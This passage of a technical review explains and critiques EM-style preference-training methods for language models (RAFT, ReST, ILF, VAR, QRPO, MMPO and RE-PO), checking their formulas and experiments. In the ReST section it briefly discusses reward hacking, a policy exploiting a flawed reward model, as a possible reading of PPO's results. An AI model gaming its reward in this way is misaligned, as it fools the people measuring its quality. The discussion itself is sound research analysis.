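PMPO followed a series of simpler methods that discard bad responses and fine-tune on the rest. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) used the best-of-group rule. In each round they sampled up to 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, kept the highest-reward response to each prompt, and fine-tuned on the kept responses for two passes. The policy was LLaMA-7B, already fine-tuned on the preferred responses in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. The reward model had 3 billion parameters and agreed with about 75% of held-out human choices.

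| Model | Reward | Perplexity on preferred responses | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.77 | 3.78 | 145 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | 2.08 | 4.16 | 128 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.47 | 125 |
| RAFT, best of 8 | 2.14 | 3.92 | 146 |
| RAFT, best of 32 | 2.29 | 4.03 | 156 |

*Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts a given text, so lower is better. RAFT reached about the same reward as PPO but raised perplexity on human-approved responses less. Adding a KL penalty to RAFT lowered the reward and the drift from the original model, but barely changed perplexity. Dong and colleagues conclude that the penalty is optional for RAFT, but that PPO needs it to keep its responses fluent and varied.

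Dong and colleagues also had GPT-4 and seven human raters compare responses to 100 prompts. In the human comparisons, RAFT won 66, lost 14 and tied 20 against PPO with the stronger KL penalty. It won 44 and lost 32 against the PPO model with the weaker penalty and higher reward, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five if the two models were equally good. GPT-4 chose RAFT over this second PPO model 69 times and the reverse 28 times, perhaps because it tends to favour longer responses and RAFT's were about 30 tokens longer on average.

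The PPO baseline was also at a disadvantage. Dong and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried to train the whole model with PPO, so they used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. RAFT updated every weight, so the gap between the methods may come partly from how much of the model each could change. Still, RAFT's lower memory use is a practical advantage. It can run generation, scoring and fine-tuning separately with one model loaded at a time, while PPO needed four loaded at once.

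This separation also allows one model to learn from another's responses. The reward of GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, rose from −1.23 to 0.21 when it trained on its own best samples, and reached 0.74 when it trained on LLaMA's. In EM terms, the stronger model improves the target distribution, and the M-step stays the same because it can use responses from any source.

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) applied a similar method to machine translation in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. A *Grow* step samples and scores a batch of translations, and each *Improve* step is an M-step on that batch with a higher score threshold than the last. Reusing each batch saves compute because sampling takes a lot of it. The original human translations stay in the training data to keep the policy from diverging.

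On a German-to-English dataset, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 100, the results were:

| Method | Average reward | Distinct samples, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | 70.9 | 16 |
| ReST, one Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 | 16 |
| ReST, one Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 | 16 |
| ReST, two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 | 32 |
| PPO | 71.6 | 24 |

The second row shows that the filter accounts for most of the gain. Training on all the model's own translations added one point, and filtering the same batch added almost six more.

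PPO's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change. Gulcehre and colleagues see this as a possible sign of reward hacking. However, a policy that exploits a reward model should gain a lot of reward, and PPO ended only 0.7 points above supervised learning. A PPO run that worked poorly would explain both the drop in BLEU and the small gain in reward at least as well, so the table is stronger evidence that ReST beats supervised learning than that it beats PPO.

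Human raters scored translations from 0 to 6 and rated every ReST variant above supervised learning, which is direct evidence that the method improved quality. But they ranked the variants differently from the reward model. A second Grow step raised the reward, yet people preferred the models trained with only one. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that the reward model became less reliable as the policy moved away from the data it started with. GPT-4's judgements revealed the same problem in PMPO, and here it appeared after only two rounds.

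Human ratings also gave a different comparison of the losses for the Improve step than reward did. Plain fine-tuning on the filtered translations gave the highest reward, but a variant based on V-MPO, with a learned value function and a KL term, did well in the human ratings. Gulcehre and colleagues credit these additions with preventing the policy from overfitting to the reward model. If they are right, researchers who compare EM weighting rules only by reward could choose the wrong one.

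### Written comments as a guide to the E-step

All of these methods choose among responses that a model produced without help. If none of the samples is good, selection cannot fix them. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, use written comments to obtain better responses. Their method, *imitation learning from language feedback* (ILF), works as follows:

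1. A model writes a first response, such as a summary of a Reddit post.
2. A person describes its most important shortcoming in writing.
3. A model uses the comment to write five revised versions.
4. A model judges how well each revision incorporates the comment, and the best one is kept.
5. The policy trains to produce that revision from the original prompt alone, without seeing the first response or the comment.

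Scheurer and colleagues present the method as Bayesian inference, but the mathematics is close to EM. Their target distribution gives each response a probability proportional to its exponentiated reward, and training minimises the KL divergence with the target as the first argument, as in an M-step. Keeping only the best revision corresponds to letting the target's temperature go to zero.

The main difference is that their target does not include the reference policy. Each revision should therefore be weighted by its target probability divided by the probability that the revision process would produce it. Nobody can compute that second probability, because it involves a sum over every possible first response and comment, so Scheurer and colleagues assume it is the same for all revisions. This makes the method practical, but nothing in the objective keeps the policy near its starting point.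 In their measurements, fine-tuning on revisions changed the model more than fine-tuning on human-written summaries did.

The experiments tested the method on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, using comments on 5,000 summaries. Human evaluators then ranked each model's summaries against human-written ones.

| Method | Win rate against human-written summaries |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the first summaries | 22.5% |
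| GPT-3 fine-tuned on those first summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on revisions (ILF) | 31.3% |
| ILF, then best-of-64 with a reward model | 50.8% |

Each win rate has a standard error of just under 2 points, so ILF's 2.4-point lead over human-written summaries could easily be noise. Matching them is still notable, because writing a comment may take less skill than writing a good summary. With only 100 comments, ILF did worse than the model that wrote the first summaries.

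The last row comes from a separate evaluation and adds a reward model trained on people's choices between two summaries. Using this reward model to pick the best of 64 samples from the model that wrote the first summaries also beat every fine-tuned model. Combining the comments and the comparisons did better than using either alone, so they seem to contribute different information. However, much of the improvement requires 64 samples for every query.

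A separate test measured how much the comments help. People preferred a revision to the first summary 59.4% of the time when the model revised without a comment, 63.9% with one, and 69.1% when the scoring model also picked the best of five. The model could therefore achieve more than half of the single-revision improvement without feedback. The comments did change what it fixed, as revisions addressed the most important criticism 49.6% of the time when the model had seen it, compared with 30.8% when it had not.

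The method also needed a large model to make the revisions. When Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to remove specific words from a sentence, the largest did it exactly right 38.5% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter version 8.2%. Smaller models have become much better at following instructions since 2023, so the revisions probably no longer require a large one. Later work also removed the human commenter. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which Scheurer and colleagues cite, a language model writes the criticism and the policy learns from the revised responses.

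### What developers report about their own models

Some developers describe EM-type steps in their model reports, usually calling them "rejection sampling". For Llama 3, released in 2024, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 responses to a prompt, fine-tuned on the one a reward model rated best, and then trained the model further with DPO. Google's 2025 report on Gemma 3 lists BOND, which trains a policy to reproduce the results of best-of-n sampling. For its R1 reasoning model, described in a 2025 report, DeepSeek sampled responses from a checkpoint already trained with reinforcement learning, filtered them and used about 600,000 in a new round of supervised fine-tuning.

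These reports show that selecting and imitating good responses works on models far larger than Gemma 2B or LLaMA-7B, and that developers with large budgets consider it worth the compute. They are weak evidence that EM is better than the alternatives, because they rarely compare the finished model with one trained the same way but without that step. Llama 3's quality also depends on its data, its supervised examples and DPO.

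Unlike the filters in the experiments above, DeepSeek's filter for reasoning responses mainly checked whether the answer was correct, so the result provides little evidence about learning from human preferences. The samples also came from a model that reinforcement learning had already improved, so the fine-tuning passed on abilities that another method had produced, much as GPT-Neo learned from LLaMA's responses in RAFT.

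## Experiments on fixed preference data

Many developers train on a dataset collected beforehand instead of having the policy generate new responses. UltraFeedback, a widely used example, has 64,000 prompts, each with four responses written by several language models and scored by GPT-4. Training on such data takes much less compute because no model has to generate text during training. It also gives the policy less opportunity to exploit a reward model, because the reward model scores the responses in the dataset rather than the policy's own.

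An EM method needs samples from the reference policy, preferably several for each prompt. But preference datasets often have only one or two responses per prompt, and other models or people may have written those responses.

### Responses that the reference policy did not write

The target distribution is the reference policy reweighted by success, so the M-step averages over the reference policy's own responses. If the responses come from another source, with distribution $\mu(y \mid x)$, each weight needs an extra factor:

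$$w(x, y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\tau)}{Z(x)}$$

This correction, called *importance sampling*, is rarely practical. Nobody knows $\mu$ for a dataset that mixes responses from many models. Even with one known source, the ratio varies enormously. If the source gives each token in a 200-token response 1.05 times the probability that the reference policy does, the whole response is about 17,000 times as likely under the source.

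If a method leaves the ratio out, the policy moves towards a reweighted version of the dataset rather than of the reference. Suppose the reference policy gives a short answer 90% of the time and a long one 10% of the time, the dataset contains equal numbers of each, and all the rewards are equal. The policy should then stay the same, but weighted fine-tuning without the ratio would move it to half short and half long answers. A very high temperature $\tau$ should also keep the policy at the reference, but here it makes all the weights equal, so the policy learns to imitate the dataset.

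Training on fixed responses can be an advantage if a better model wrote them, as when GPT-Neo was trained on LLaMA's samples in the RAFT experiments. But the improvement then comes from the better responses, and not necessarily from the weights the EM method gives them. The most informative baseline for an EM method on fixed data is therefore plain fine-tuning on the same responses.

Having few responses per prompt causes a separate problem with the normaliser. When the policy generates four responses to a prompt, the training program can divide each exponentiated reward by the sum of all four. With only one response, this always gives a weight of 1. Skipping the division would favour prompts whose responses all score highly. If every response to one prompt scores about 5 and every response to another scores about 2, then at $\tau = 1$ responses to the first would get about 20 times as much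 weight, although none of them is better than its alternatives.

### How VAR estimates the normaliser

VAR, the method from Du and colleagues that uses only positive weights, is derived as an ordinary M-step in which each response has the weight $\exp(r(x,y)/\tau)/Z(x)$. What VAR adds is a way to estimate $Z(x)$ without generating anything. For each prompt $x_i$ in a batch of $B$ prompt-response pairs, it uses all the responses in the batch:

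$$\hat{Z}(x_i) = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{j=1}^{B} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j \mid x_i) \exp(r(x_i, y_j)/\tau)$$

VAR estimates how well the reference policy answers a prompt by using a batch of responses, all but one of which answer other prompts. For a question about petrol tanks, a batch of eight might include a lasagne recipe and six other unrelated texts. Du and colleagues justify this by assuming that the batch is spread uniformly over all possible responses. This cannot hold for a batch of eight, because almost all possible token sequences are nonsense and the few good answers to a prompt account for most of its normaliser. The reward model must also score responses against prompts they don't answer, although it learned from comparisons that normally pair two answers to the same prompt.

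VAR adds little to training time. The reward model can score every pairing before training starts, so the only extra work during training is some calculations with the frozen reference policy. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one pass through the data took 37 minutes with VAR, 32 with DPO and 28 with plain fine-tuning.

### Whether the reward affects VAR's weights

The published formula has a surprising consequence. VAR gives response $y_i$ the weight $\exp(r(x_i, y_i)/\tau) / \hat{Z}(x_i)$. Dividing the top and bottom by the exponentiated reward gives

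$$w_i = \frac{B}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j \mid x_i) \exp\big((r(x_i, y_j) - r(x_i, y_i))/\tau\big)}$$

The reward now appears only in the terms for other prompts' responses. If the reference policy would practically never give those responses to $x_i$, the terms vanish and the weight becomes $B / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i)$. This weight doesn't depend on the reward, so a good response and a bad one get the same weight if they are equally likely under the reference policy.

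The remaining weights would also be unusable. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a 100-token response gets a weight of about $10^{31}$ in a batch of eight, and a 120-token response gets about a million times more. Nearly all of the training signal would then come from the least likely response. The experiments produced working models, so the code probably computes something different, which the paper's appendix does not describe. It might average log-probabilities over tokens, which would bring the terms to a similar size and let the reward matter.

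*Simplify RLHF as Reward-Weighted SFT* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gave a different formula. It multiplied the exponentiated reward by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i)$ and divided by the sum over the batch, which keeps every weight between 0 and 1. If the other prompts' responses have negligible probability, each weight becomes 1 and VAR turns into plain fine-tuning. But if the batch contains a much shorter response, that response can be more probable than the correct one even though it answers a different question. The correct response's weight then falls towards 0, mainly because of length. The reported reward scores for VAR and DPO are the same in both versions, so at most one of the formulas describes those runs.

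The paper's tests of the estimate do not rule out cancellation. In experiments on UltraFeedback with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the average score on four benchmarks was 67.49 with a batch size of two, 68.28 with four and 68.42 with eight. Estimating the normaliser with fresh samples from the reference policy gave 68.32. Du and colleagues conclude that their estimate, which takes less computation, is good enough, but the scores would also be similar if the weights had little effect on training.

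They also found that the variance of $\hat{Z}(x)$ drops sharply as the batch grows from two to eight. If a single term dominates the sum, this happens automatically because the formula divides that term by $B$. A batch four times as large then cuts the variance by a factor of 16 without making the estimate any more accurate.

A comparison with plain fine-tuning on the same responses would show whether the reward weighting has any effect. Du and colleagues describe selecting UltraFeedback responses for such a run, but their benchmark table does not include its results. Their reward tables also omit them, although half of the experiments begin with supervised fine-tuning.

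### VAR compared with DPO

In their main experiments, Du and colleagues trained models on OffsetBias, a set of 8,500 preference examples designed to counter common biases in reward models, such as favouring longer answers. They chose it because reward models trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data often scored the rejected response above the preferred one. They tested the models on Anthropic's prompts. The table gives average scores from a reward model trained on OffsetBias, for policies that started from either the pre-trained model or a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) version of it.

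| Model | DPO | VAR | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 45.66 | 57.44 | 62.98 | 65.84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.42 | 61.51 | 69.00 | 68.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.48 | 62.06 | 68.04 | 68.32 |
| Llama 2 13B | 51.61 | 60.56 | 59.24 | 64.09 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 55.93 | 59.00 | 58.68 | 61.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 56.41 | 65.73 | 59.86 | 66.69 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.17 | 67.24 | 57.98 | 68.75 |
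| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.35 | 67.98 | 61.77 | 67.65 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57.03 | 66.94 | 67.97 | 69.22 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, 4-bit | 34.02 | 48.73 | 30.61 | 52.45 |

VAR leads in 19 of the 20 comparisons, usually by more when the model has had no prior fine-tuning. This larger lead would be expected even if VAR were only fine-tuning, because a pre-trained model has not yet learned to answer as an assistant. Imitating good answers teaches this directly, whereas DPO only teaches the model to prefer one answer to another.

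Some of the DPO runs also appear to have gone wrong. The 32-billion-parameter model scored lower after DPO than before training, when it scored 37.27. On the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, fine-tuning before DPO lowered the final score by 5.2 and 3.6 points. The learning rate is a likely cause. Du and colleagues used rates of $10^{-5}$ and $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for both methods, whereas Rafailov and colleagues' default for DPO was $10^{-6}$.

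The learning rate also makes the stability results harder to interpret. On three Llama models, DPO's reward on held-out OffsetBias examples fluctuated and began to fall early in training, while VAR's rose gradually and then levelled off. This is the most direct evidence that VAR trains more smoothly than DPO, but too high a learning rate could also have caused DPO's decline. Repeating DPO at $10^{-6}$ would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

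The reward model that scored the results also supplied VAR's training weights. This could favour VAR over DPO, which learned only from the comparisons. But if the reward cancels out of the weights, VAR does not have this advantage, and reward weighting cannot explain its lead.

However, the reward model favoured long answers, which would have helped DPO. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO's responses were about twice as long as VAR's, which were about as long as the fine-tuned model's. One test prompt asked how to look up the size of a car's petrol tank. SFT followed by VAR gave a two-sentence answer that recommended the owner's manual and scored 31.69. DPO without SFT produced a list with repeated steps and scored 52.33. SFT followed by DPO scored 60.75 with a long answer that digressed into limits on storing gas fuels. VAR's lead in average reward is more impressive given this bias,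 but the reward is poor evidence of quality because it can rate a repetitive list 20 points above a correct answer.

### Other measures of VAR's quality

Du and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with the preferred answers in the test data. VAR had a higher win rate than DPO on most models, but the two were about level on Llama 2 13B and DPO was slightly ahead on Qwen2.5 14B. On the Qwen models up to 14 billion parameters, VAR had higher win rates without prior fine-tuning than with it, but its reward-model scores were higher with prior fine-tuning on all but the 7-billion-parameter model.

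A separate test used versions of Llama that Meta had already trained on human preferences.

| Llama model | DPO's win rate | VAR's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 1B | 29.2% | 61.5% |
| 3.2 3B | 66.4% | 73.6% |
| 3.1 8B | 49.4% | 71.1% |

With 396 test prompts, each rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gaps at 1 and 8 billion parameters are too large to be due to chance. DPO was ahead of VAR in one category, prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, where it won 76% of the 3-billion-parameter model's comparisons and VAR won 63%. Du and colleagues do not report win rates for the models before this extra training, so VAR may have improved them or just damaged them less than DPO did.

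The experiments on UltraFeedback used 10,000 prompts. VAR and A-LoL trained on the highest-rated response to each, and DPO on the highest- and lowest-rated. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Method | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | BBH (reasoning) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 67.1 | 86.1 | 64.6 | 29.3 | 61.8 |
| DPO | 68.6 | 74.5 | 33.5 | 53.1 | 57.4 |
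| A-LoL | 68.6 | 65.0 | 54.9 | 61.1 | 62.4 |
| VAR | 69.1 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 61.4 | 68.4 |

VAR had the best average, but the improvement over the pre-trained model came from BBH. On the other three benchmarks, VAR's average was 70.8, compared with 72.6 before training, because its mathematics score fell by almost 12 points. All three methods raised the BBH score by more than 20 points, so the trained models may simply have become better at giving answers in the format the benchmark requires. VAR preserved the model's programming ability much better than DPO. On Llama 2 7B, which started from a very low average of 13.8, VAR reached 24.2, A-LoL 22.7 and DPO 20.9.

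Neither DPO nor VAR was clearly better on two benchmarks of general conversation. On AlpacaEval 2.0, DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 8.73% and VAR had 8.26%. On Arena-Hard, which uses more difficult prompts, VAR's win rate was 10.8% and DPO's was 8.6%. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and Arena-Hard has 500, so either gap could be due to chance. DPO also scored only 0.2 points higher than the untrained model on Arena-Hard, so VAR's lead there was over a baseline that had barely improved on that benchmark.

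### VAR compared with GRPO

Du and colleagues compared VAR with GRPO to test whether a fixed dataset can replace fresh samples.

| Model and method | Average reward | Time for one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, GRPO | 68.23 | 2 h 54 min |
| Qwen2.5 3B, VAR | 67.25 | 42 min |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SFT, then GRPO | 60.34 | 3 h 8 min |
| Llama 3.2 3B, VAR | 61.51 | 37 min |

GRPO did slightly better on Qwen, and VAR did slightly better on Llama. On Llama, GRPO needed supervised fine-tuning first to train stably, whereas VAR did not.

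The Llama result seems to reflect a weak GRPO run. SFT followed by DPO reached 69.00 on the same model, almost 9 points more than SFT followed by GRPO. GRPO should do well on this measure, because it trains directly on the reward model that scores the results and can search for responses that reward model rates highly. VAR's 1.2-point lead therefore shows little about what a properly tuned GRPO could achieve. But on Qwen, GRPO scored 10 points more than SFT followed by DPO, so the ranking of the baselines depends heavily on the individual runs.

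VAR was 5.1 times as fast as GRPO per pass on Llama and 4.1 times as fast on Qwen. Most of GRPO's time goes to generating responses, so a large saving is plausible. But VAR's figures apparently leave out the time spent computing reward scores before training. With batches of eight, this means scoring eight responses per prompt, or about 68,000 across the dataset. The time for one pass also doesn't show how long each method takes to reach a given level of quality.

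### An exact normaliser from quantiles

Quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), which Simon Matrenok, Skander Moalla and Caglar Gulcehre published in 2025, avoids estimating the normaliser. It replaces each reward with its *quantile* $u(x, y)$, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. A response that scores at least as high as 90% of them has a quantile of 0.9, whatever scale the reward model uses.

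The quantiles of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 as long as there are no ties. This is true for every prompt, so the normaliser is a known number:

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{u/\tau}\, du = \tau\big(e^{1/\tau} - 1\big)$$

For $\tau = 0.1$ it is about 2,203. Under the target distribution, a response at the 90th percentile should be 3.7 times as likely as under the reference policy, and a median response about one-fifteenth as likely. QRPO trains the policy to match these ratios by minimising a squared error:

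$$\Big(u(x,y) - \tau \log Z - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big)^2$$

This squared-error loss has the same target distribution as EM with the quantile as the reward, although minimising it is not an M-step. It also needs no importance ratio, because the correct ratio between the policy and the reference for a given response does not depend on who wrote it. The training data can therefore come from any source. The loss can lower the probability of bad responses and still be bounded below, since a squared error is never negative.

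Quantiles also limit the effect of scoring errors. At $\tau = 0.1$, a response can become at most ten times as likely as under the reference, however inflated its score. But quantiles ignore the size of score differences, so a response slightly better than the alternatives gets the same quantile as one that is far better.

QRPO also needs more than the dataset. To estimate a response's quantile, a developer must first sample and score several responses from the reference policy for each prompt. Generation happens only once, before training, but a small sample gives a rough estimate. With four reference responses, the estimate can take only five values. Right-or-wrong rewards produce many ties, so the formula for $Z$ no longer holds.

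### MMPO's hidden response

Saeed Najafi and Alona Fyshe use only the two responses in each preference pair to approximate the sum over responses. They call their method MMPO, for maximum-marginal-likelihood preference optimisation, and describe it in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*. As in the EM derivation, the response is the hidden variable, and the objective is the logarithm of a policy's chance of success:

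$$\log \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)}, \qquad R(x,y) = r(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The second part of $R$ favours responses that the reference policy finds likely, and $\beta$ sets how much. With only the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$, the objective becomes $\log(e^{s_w} + e^{s_l})$, where $s$ is $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + R(x,y)$ for each response. Its gradient is

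$$\sigma(s_w - s_l)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \sigma(s_l - s_w)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

The two sigmoid weights add to one. Each is the E-step's probability that its response was the hidden one, just as the E-step in the coin example divided a set of tosses between two coins. If $s_w$ exceeds $s_l$ by 1, the preferred response gets a weight of 0.73 and the rejected one gets 0.27.

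MMPO has no reward model, so it replaces the reward with a fixed bonus for each response. The bonus is 0.9 for preferred responses, a value chosen by tuning for all four models, and 0.1 for rejected ones. MMPO adds $\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ to the bonus and rescales the sums across each batch to lie between 0 and 1.

After this rescaling, the preference has very little influence on the sigmoid weights. The rescaled scores of two responses can differ by at most 1, but the log-probabilities of whole responses often differ by dozens. If the preferred response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 150, and each token has a log-probability of −1, then $s_w$ is about 50 below $s_l$, and the rejected response gets practically all the weight. Najafi and Fyshe prove that the preferred response gets the larger weight if $s_w$ is at least as large as $s_l$. To encourage that condition,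 they add another term to the objective, $\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$, modelled on DPO's loss.

### MMPO compared with DPO and SimPO

Najafi and Fyshe trained four models for up to five passes through about 73,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and a smaller dataset called Orca. Two AI judges, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, then compared each model's answers to the 805 AlpacaEval questions with its answers before preference training. The table gives each method's best length-controlled win rate over all settings and passes, with its average accuracy on ten general benchmarks at that same setting and pass.

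| Model | MMPO win rate | DPO win rate | MMPO accuracy | DPO accuracy | DPO's learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 68.1% | 16.3% | 34.1 | 32.8 | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| SmolLM2 360M | 67.5% | 71.8% | 36.5 | 35.0 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 67.3% | 51.5% | 43.9 | 43.7 | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.4% | 64.5% | 54.8 | 57.4 | $10^{-5}$ |

MMPO had a higher win rate on the two models where DPO used the highest learning rate. A DPO model that wins only 16% of comparisons with its starting point has become much worse, so tuning led to a harmful setting. Najafi and Fyshe selected settings by how often each method scored the preferred response above the rejected one. DPO can improve on that measure while its responses degenerate, because its loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. With lower learning rates, DPO's win rate was higher than MMPO's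 by 4.3 points at 360 million parameters and 1.1 at 8 billion.

SimPO did worse than both methods in most of these experiments. On the 135-million-parameter model it peaked at about 37% and then fell to between 5% and 20%, and on the 360-million-parameter model it never got much above 41%. Najafi and Fyshe could not reproduce SimPO's reported advantage over DPO. They point out that SimPO's original experiments updated every weight of 8-billion-parameter models, whereas theirs used smaller models or low-rank adaptation.

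Their claim that MMPO preserves general abilities better than DPO also depends on model size. At its best win rate, MMPO had higher benchmark accuracy than DPO on the three smaller models, but by only 0.2 points on the 1-billion-parameter model. On the largest model, DPO was 2.6 points ahead.

The main claim about stability is that MMPO's results stayed close together across $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5, while those of DPO and SimPO varied a great deal. The abstract of the conference version (EACL 2026) repeats this claim. On the 1-billion-parameter model, DPO's win rate fell from 44.7% to 11.8% with $\beta = 0.01$, but reached 51.4% late in training with $\beta = 0.05$. MMPO was less stable during training than across values of $\beta$. On the same model, its win rate reached 62–67% within two passes through the data, then fell to 51–54% by the fifth.

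### What MMPO's printed loss trains

The code printed in the paper suggests a simple reason why $\beta$ has so little effect. The code adds the two terms of the loss without any weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log(e^{s_w} + e^{s_l}) - \log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

The logarithm of a sigmoid can be rewritten as

$$\log \sigma(s_w - s_l) = s_w - \log(e^{s_w} + e^{s_l})$$

Substituting this into the loss cancels both long logarithms and leaves $\mathcal{L} = -s_w$. For example, if $s_w = -1$ and $s_l = -2$, the first term is 0.687 and the second is 0.313, which add to 1.

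The score $s_w$ is the log-probability of the preferred response plus its rescaled bonus, and the bonus does not depend on the trained policy. The gradient of the loss is therefore $-\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, the same as in supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. The rejected responses, the reference policy, the bonus and $\beta$ have no effect on training. This happens because MMPO's main term trains the policy to imitate the rejected response with weight $\sigma(s_l - s_w)$, and the added term moves that weight to the preferred response.

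If this code produced the results, MMPO is stable across $\beta$ because $\beta$ does nothing, and the remaining variation between runs is noise. The comparison with DPO would then test plain fine-tuning against DPO. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiment, fine-tuning on preferred responses did not significantly improve the model, but here it would have beaten the starting model in about two-thirds of comparisons. The difference is plausible, because much larger models wrote most of the responses in UltraFeedback and Orca, and a model with 135 million parameters can learn a lot from imitating them.

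One ablation is a partial check on this. By the same algebra, removing the rescaling should leave the gradient unchanged, because the rescaling alters only numbers that cancel. Najafi and Fyshe report that removing it slightly raised the 360-million-parameter model's win rate and lowered its peak benchmark accuracy. Either these changes are noise or the experiments used different code from the printed version. The paper does not report repeated runs, which would help show which explanation is right.

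Removing the added term leaves only the sigmoid-weighted objective, so it should make a real difference. The change slightly raised the win rate and lowered peak accuracy. Najafi and Fyshe take this as evidence that the model learns preferences from the sigmoid-weighted objective alone. But that objective gives most of its weight to whichever response the policy already assigns a higher probability, which is often the shorter one. The model may instead have improved because imitating either response in a pair is useful when much larger models wrote both.

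In the other ablations, dividing each log-probability by the response's length raised benchmark accuracy but did not significantly raise win rate. Rewarding randomness in the policy's choices lowered both.

The cancellation requires the two terms to have equal weight. If the added term has weight $c$, the loss is $-c\,s_w - (1-c)\log(e^{s_w} + e^{s_l})$, so the rejected response and $\beta$ affect training for any $c$ other than 1. Neither the printed code nor the list of tuned settings includes such a weight. Repeating the experiments with $c = 0.5$, alongside plain fine-tuning on the preferred responses, would test whether MMPO remains stable when $\beta$ affects training.

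## Experiments on unreliable labels and disagreeing annotators

The EM methods so far treated the response as the hidden variable. Other methods use EM to infer whether a feedback label is right, or what kind of person gave it. The E-step produces weights, which the M-step can then use in an ordinary preference loss such as DPO's.

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene used EM to jointly estimate each item's correct label and each annotator's error rates from several noisy labels per item. *Users as Annotators* (2025) builds on this work to model how users behave when they compare a language model's responses.

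In this setting, EM guarantees that no iteration lowers the probability of the recorded labels. It therefore searches for the account of the annotators that best explains their choices. That account can be wrong if the method makes false assumptions about why annotators disagree.

### How RE-PO estimates whether a label is right

Robust enhanced policy optimisation (RE-PO), presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, assumes that every comparison has one correct answer. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each annotator a *reliability* $\rho$, the probability that the annotator records the correct answer. If the current policy gives probability $p$ to the recorded preference, the E-step computes the probability that the label is correct:

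$$w = \frac{p\,\rho}{p\,\rho + (1-p)(1-\rho)}$$

Suppose $p = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.9$. The policy gives the label a probability below one half, but the annotator is usually right, so $w = 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07)$, or about 0.79. If $p = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.7$, the policy's low probability outweighs the annotator's reliability, and $w$ is about 0.21.

The M-step trains the policy to minimise $-w \log p - (1-w) \log(1-p)$, which treats the label as correct with weight $w$ and as reversed with weight $1-w$. It also updates each annotator's reliability to the average $w$ over that annotator's $N$ labels:

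$$\rho_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i$$

An annotator whose three labels have weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 gets a reliability $\rho$ of 0.7, the average of the weights. In practice, RE-PO moves $\rho$ a tenth of the way towards the average in each training batch, which avoids a pass through the whole dataset.

Under DPO, the push towards the recorded preference is proportional to $1-p$. Under RE-PO it is proportional to $w-p$, which is positive whenever $\rho$ exceeds 0.5. This implies that, for such annotators, a low $w$ weakens the push but does not reverse it, although Cao and colleagues write that it makes training reverse direction, towards the true preference. The table shows both pushes for an annotator with a reliability of 0.9.

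| Policy's probability for the label, $p$ | Probability that the label is correct, $w$ | DPO's push | RE-PO's push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

DPO gives the most weight to the labels that are least likely under the policy, whereas RE-PO gives them almost none. RE-PO trains towards the opposite preference only if it estimates that the annotator is wrong more often than right.

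### RE-PO's gains over standard losses

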